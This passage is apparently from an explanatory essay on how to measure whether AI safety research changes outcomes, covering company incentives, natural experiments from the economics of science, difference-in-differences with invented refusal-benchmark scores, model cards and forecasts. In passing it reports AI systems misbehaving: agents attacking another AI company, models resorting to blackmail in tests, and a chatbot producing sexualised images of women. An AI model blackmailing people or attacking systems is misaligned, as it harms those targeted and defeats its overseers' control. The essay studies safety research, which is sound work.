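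Companies may also do too little work even on topics that interest them. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If so, Cotton-Barratt's model implies that each additional researcher could bring results forward considerably. Publications are a less reliable guide to effort than headcounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) finds that safety's share of Anthropic's publications has fallen steadily, but notes that the capabilities side of the company may simply have become more vocal.

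The incentives can also change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a later forum post, argues that the incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. In the post's model, a company spends on safety up to the level its commercial interest justifies. If that level is 20 researchers and outsiders supply the equivalent of five, the company may employ only 15, and the total stays the same. This is one way Cotton-Barratt's assumption about other funders can fail.

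The post concludes that outside funders gain little from supporting research that a company might do itself within a few months, and more from supporting ambitious technical approaches or policy work. It also warns that preventing small, visible incidents may delay the government action they would have prompted. But it has no data on how much companies cut back their own research when outsiders help, and they seem unlikely to cut back by the full amount when the outside work differs much from theirs. The post also acknowledges that who does the work matters, because people who care only about measurable safety scores may hide problems instead of fixing them.

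Even when a technique exists, a company may not use it until forced to. *Why AI safety should be for profit* describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days around the start of 2026. Users had been removing women's clothing from photographs with it since at least May 2025, but by this account xAI left safeguards unused for eight months and responded only under financial and legal pressure. xAI probably didn't need new research to prevent this, since other developers already blocked requests of this kind. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which introduces a review of 77 organisations by Michael Dickens for Rethink Priorities, lists advocacy for adopting such measures as a neglected area, because research reduces risk only if companies and governments act on it.

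## Studies that could measure the effect of research

Economists of science can sometimes use a natural experiment to estimate what would have happened without a research project. A natural experiment is an event that changes who does research, or who gets money for it, for reasons that have little to do with how promising the work is. Some of the best-documented examples come from biology and medicine, where public records link researchers to their grants and publications.

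### When a leading scientist dies

If a scientist's work is redundant, others should fill the gap when that scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took each paper that a scientist had led in the five years before death, used the PubMed database to find articles on closely related topics, and treated each group of articles as a subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others, built around papers from the same journals and years whose lead authors were similar but still alive. Publication rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the deaths, which suggests the comparison is fair.

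After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group would predict, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline cost a subfield about 2% of its output, while other people added nearly 8%. Overall output rose by an estimated 5.2%, with a 95% interval from about −1% to 11%. (These counts leave out the dead scientist's own papers.)

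The subfields evidently did not need a particular leader to keep producing papers. But the researchers who entered them probably didn't write the papers the dead scientist would have written. All the growth came from articles that cited no earlier work in the subfield, and the number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. A count of papers can't show whether the same results were still found as early as they would have been had the scientist lived.

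The finding may not apply to AI safety. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, so a subfield that loses its leader has many potential replacements. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams, and safety research on the largest AI models is closer to big science. Senior safety researchers also leave companies for reasons that may be connected with the work, such as a dispute about its direction, so their departures are a worse natural experiment than the deaths. Only 41% of the deaths were sudden, but the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

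### Grants near a cutoff

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the United States, scores grant applications and funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants who just missed the cutoff are probably about as good as those who just made it, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the grant. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard grants worth roughly $1.7 million. It estimates that a grant led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

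This result mainly suggests that the grant was redundant, rather than the research. Jacob and Lefgren consider it consistent with a competitive market for research funding, in which a rejected applicant can often find money elsewhere and do the research anyway. We also learn little from the comparison about the highest-scoring proposals, because they were never close to the cutoff.

AI safety has fewer funders, so a rejection there could end a project or push the applicant into a company job. A similar study would also probably need more applicants than safety funders have. If one extra paper is a 7% increase, applicants otherwise published about 14. If the standard deviation is also 14 (an invented figure), the study would need about 3,100 applicants on each side of the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting a one-paper difference.

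In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) examined whether NIH funding leads companies to produce more patents. They divided the funding into research areas by disease, scientific field and year. Within a narrow window around the funding cutoff, about half of an area's applications should succeed. If seven of ten succeed, the area receives two more grants than expected. These windfalls appear to be random, so the researchers could use them to estimate the effect of the extra money.

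An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0 to 5.3. A simpler estimate that doesn't rely on windfalls is 3.6, with an interval of about 2 to 5. More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study that looked only at that disease would have missed them.

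The patent count included company patents in related areas even if they cited no NIH research. If companies had cut their own research when public money arrived, those patents would have fallen and cancelled the gain. The net increase is therefore evidence that public research as a whole was not redundant. This increase is compatible with the 7% result because Jacob and Lefgren followed individual applicants, whereas the patent study covered whole areas, including companies that built on research they hadn't paid for.

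A safety funder that kept its scores and cutoffs could look for windfalls in the same way, but it would lack a good measure of what the funding led to. Drug companies depend on patents to profit from their research, and patents cite earlier articles, but an AI company can adopt a refusal technique without filing a patent. Even for drugs, the citations are an imperfect record, because applicants cite some articles for legal reasons and leave out others that influenced them.

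### Teams beaten to publication

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database before publication. The database keeps the structure confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find races in which separate teams had uploaded the same or a closely related protein before any could see a rival's result. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of all projects.

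Two teams raced to determine how the same two proteins fit together. The team at the University of California, Irvine released its structure on 19 June 2013, and the team at Leiden University released its own on 21 August. The Leiden team wrote that the position and orientation of the two proteins were essentially identical in both studies. This is unusually direct evidence of redundancy, because it shows that without the Irvine team, the world would have waited about two months longer for the structure.

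The share of redundant projects could be much higher than 5%, because the races don't include teams that gave up early or teams that would have started later. But researchers' impressions may exaggerate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, while the actual rate in the data was 3%. A researcher's belief that someone else was about to publish is therefore weak evidence that their work was redundant.

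Citations are also a poor guide, because a paper can be widely cited even if another paper has already reported the same discovery. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, but still accounted for 44% of each race's total.

AI safety has no equivalent database, and its problems rarely have a single right answer. Hill and Stein chose structural biology partly because two teams studying the same protein should find the same structure. Two safety techniques can look very different and still solve the same problem, so a search for identical results would miss many cases of redundancy.

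### Developers that adopt a technique at different dates

Nobody seems to have applied any of these designs to AI safety research yet. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none, though it may have missed some. Studying adoption by AI developers is a promising place to start, because they release models repeatedly and don't all change their training at the same time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses this kind of variation to study programmers at one company who began using AI coding tools in different months. Its staggered difference-in-differences design compares each programmer's output before and after adoption, then subtracts the change over the same months among programmers whose AI use stayed the same. The same calculation would work with AI developers' safety scores in place of programmers' output.

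Suppose developer A adopts a published refusal technique between two releases and developer B does not. Their invented scores on a refusal benchmark are:

| Developer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adopter | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| B, non-adopter | 42 | 55 | +13 |

The estimated effect is

(70 − 40) − (55 − 42) = 30 − 13 = 17 points.

A's gain of 30 points includes the effects of everything else that improved between releases, so it can't all be attributed to the technique. Subtracting B's gain removes improvements that both developers would have made anyway. The two developers don't have to start at the same level.

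The estimate assumes that, without the technique, A's score would have risen by as much as B's did (the parallel-trends assumption). A would then have reached 53, so the estimated effect is 70 − 53 = 17. Nobody can observe what A would have scored without the technique, and the assumption could easily be wrong.

A might have been scaling faster than B. If A's larger model would have gained 20 points without the technique, the technique added only 10. Or B might have copied part of the method from the paper. If 8 of B's 13 points came from copying, B's ordinary gain was only 5, and the technique added 25 points to A's score. In general,

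estimate = true effect + (A's ordinary gain − B's ordinary gain) − B's gain from copying.

The same scores are compatible with all of these cases:

| What happened | A's ordinary gain | B's ordinary gain | B's gain from copying | True effect on A | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends, no copying | 13 | 13 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| A scaled faster | 20 | 13 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| B copied part of the method | 5 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
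| Both | 12 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 17 |

In the last row the two errors nearly cancel, so the estimate is close to the truth by luck.

Researchers can check whether A and B improved at the same rate over several earlier releases, as Azoulay and colleagues did with subfields before a scientist's death. They can also choose a comparison developer whose models gained about as much capability over the period. Neither step rules out the effect of another change that happened at the same time as adoption, which is a serious problem because developers often change many parts of their training between model generations.

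A developer may also adopt a technique because its last model did unusually badly. Anthropic, for example, changed its safety training after its models resorted to blackmail in tests. If part of the bad result was chance, the next score would probably improve even without the technique, so the estimate of the technique's effect would be too high.

The estimated effect also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as a share of the gap closed. If the adopter goes from 40 to 70 and a non-adopter from 80 to 90, the estimated effect is 20 in points but zero as a share of the gap, because each closed half of its gap. A researcher would have to choose the measure before seeing the results and explain why trends should be parallel on it.

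There are also few developers to compare. If one of 12 developers adopts a technique that does nothing, it still has a one in 12 chance of making the largest gain. Staggered adoption dates help, because a developer that adopts next year can serve as a comparison for one that adopts this year. Early adopters are a less safe comparison for later ones, because if an early adopter is still gaining 5 points a year from the technique, subtracting its gain makes the effect on a later adopter look 5 points too small.

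To learn whether the research was redundant, researchers would also have to keep following B. If B reaches 70 six months later with an unrelated method, the research got A there about six months sooner than that method might have. If B stays near 55 until it adopts the technique, it probably had no good substitute within reach.

A study of the effect of safety research would have to combine benchmark scores from successive model releases with information about how developers trained each model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave under pressure, lists tracking successive releases and comparing alignment methods as future work.

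### Developers that lacked access

Developers that choose not to adopt a method may care less about safety, so it is better to compare adopters with developers that had no access to it. For example, a company might use a method privately for a year before publishing it. If rivals reach similar scores during that year, the method was probably redundant. If their scores barely move until the paper appears and then rise quickly, the paper probably made a difference. This comparison fails if rivals learn the method early by hiring the company's employees or talking to them.

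*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses a related design to study the effect of an AI model rather than of safety research. In Project Glasswing, some software vendors could use a frontier model to search their own code for security flaws. The paper compares outside security researchers' work on that code with their work on other vendors' code. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing code, the effect was about one fewer Glasswing vulnerability per researcher every two years.

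Outside researchers kept looking for flaws but moved to code whose vendors lacked the model, so the project affected the comparison group too. Suppose outsiders report 100 flaws in each group, and then ten reports shift from Glasswing code to the comparison group. The counts become 90 and 110, and a difference-in-differences calculation gives an effect of −20, although Glasswing code lost only ten reports. In AI safety, outside researchers might similarly turn to B's models once A has fixed a problem. B's score would then improve partly because of A's technique, and the estimated effect on A would be too small.

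### From a paper to a training recipe

Researchers could also trace a technique from the paper to a released model. Developers usually publish a system card or model card that describes how they tested a new model and sometimes how they trained it. A useful record would show when the developer began using the technique, what it would have used instead, and how the model scored without it. A card that only names the technique shows that the developer used it, which is some evidence that the research influenced the model but not that it was necessary.

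Few cards seem likely to contain such a record. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines models whose weights anyone can download and finds that safety sections often give broad disclaimers instead of describing the tests or the failures that developers observed. How much a card covers safety depends more on which developer wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features. A list of adoption dates from these cards would therefore partly reflect which companies write thorough documentation.

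The paper also describes a "hidden heritage" problem, in which people who build on a model can't tell whether its safety behaviour came from an earlier system. If a developer's model had learned to refuse from another model's answers, its model card would mention no refusal technique, and a researcher would wrongly count the developer as a non-adopter. This is the same error as treating B as unaffected when it had copied part of the method.

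The company that invents a technique is often the one that adopts it. Strauss and colleagues report that company papers dominate citations in safety and reliability research, mainly through work on alignment and on testing models before release. A company can use its own technique long before it publishes the paper, so the publication date may come after the first adoption. They also found some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. Some techniques may therefore reach a product without a paper that a study could trace.

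### Independent rediscovery

If another team reaches the same result without seeing the paper, the time between the two results roughly indicates how long the world would have waited without the first team's work. Timestamped code, internal reports and confidential conference submissions could show when the other team finished, as upload dates do in research on proteins. Researchers could also look for such cases among pairs of papers that are often cited together, a method that Hill and Stein attribute to Bikard. But this method misses projects that a team abandoned because another team finished first.

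Teams that have already seen a rival's result are a less reliable guide to how long a discovery would have taken without the winner. In structural biology, teams beaten after collecting their data but before uploading a structure took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams beaten later. They often responded by adding more structures or more analysis of what the protein does, so their upload dates tend to exaggerate how long the original discovery would have taken.

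For AI safety, the search should include different methods that achieve the same result. If an unrelated technique would have produced the same refusal score with the same resources, it doesn't matter much that nobody else was working on the published one. As with learning from human feedback, if nobody rediscovers a technique after it is published, that is only weak evidence that the research was necessary.

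### Forecasts made before publication

Researchers could avoid some of this guesswork by collecting forecasts before a paper appears. They might ask forecasters who haven't seen the result to predict when leading models will reach 70 on a refusal benchmark if nobody publishes the technique. If the median forecast is June next year and models with the technique get there this December, the estimated gain is six months. If the forecasters expected the same score by December anyway, that is evidence that the research was redundant.

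Forecasters should not know the result, because a method can seem obvious once it has worked. They should give a range of dates, to allow for a small chance of a very long delay. Researchers could ask them separately whether the technique will work and whether another team is likely to find it. A result can be surprising but useless, and someone may still have to do the work to get a result that was expected.

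Researchers can't check these forecasts directly, because once the paper is out, nobody can observe when models would have reached 70 without it. They can only check the same people's forecasts about things that do happen, such as the next model's score, and give more weight to the forecasters who did well. Even good forecasters may not know about secret work inside companies.

Researchers might be able to collect forecasts after a study is published by using a language model trained only on earlier text, since its training data shouldn't include the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues on using language models to predict AI research outcomes. The model would still need a reliable cutoff date and a good record on similar questions, and its training data might include early drafts or discussions of the work.

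### Comparing the evidence

| Type of evidence | Question it answers | Result that would indicate redundancy | Result that would indicate counterfactual value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across released models | Do more capable models get safer scores? | None by itself; equally high scores among models without the safety work would help | None by itself | Developer effort and post-training can create or hide the correlation |
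| Controlled experiment on one model | Does the technique improve on ordinary training? | Little or no gain over ordinary training | A large gain, if no substitute was close | It can't show when someone else would have found the technique |
| Adoption at different dates | Do adopters improve more than non-adopters? | Non-adopters gain as much, or soon catch up by other means | Non-adopters stay behind until they adopt | Trends may differ, and non-adopters may copy the method |
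| Developers that lacked access | What do developers achieve without the technique? | They reach similar scores anyway | Their scores rise only after they get access | Clear cases are rare, and methods leak |
| Path from paper to training recipe | Did developers use the research? | They had an equally good method ready | They used it and had no good substitute | Developers disclose too little about training |
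| Independent rediscovery | How soon would another team have succeeded? | Another team had finished, or was months away | No team was close to this technique or a substitute | Publication gives rivals a reason to stop |
| Forecasts before publication | What did informed people expect without the research? | The same scores at about the same time | A long delay | Nobody can check what would have happened without the paper |
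| Grants near a cutoff | What did the extra money change? | Rejected projects go ahead and achieve as much | Better-funded areas achieve more, after allowing for research that companies cut | Safety funders have few applicants, and rejected ones may find other money |
| Loss of a leading researcher | Does the field depend on that person? | Others reach the same results on time | Important results arrive late or never | Counts of papers don't show whether the results are the same |
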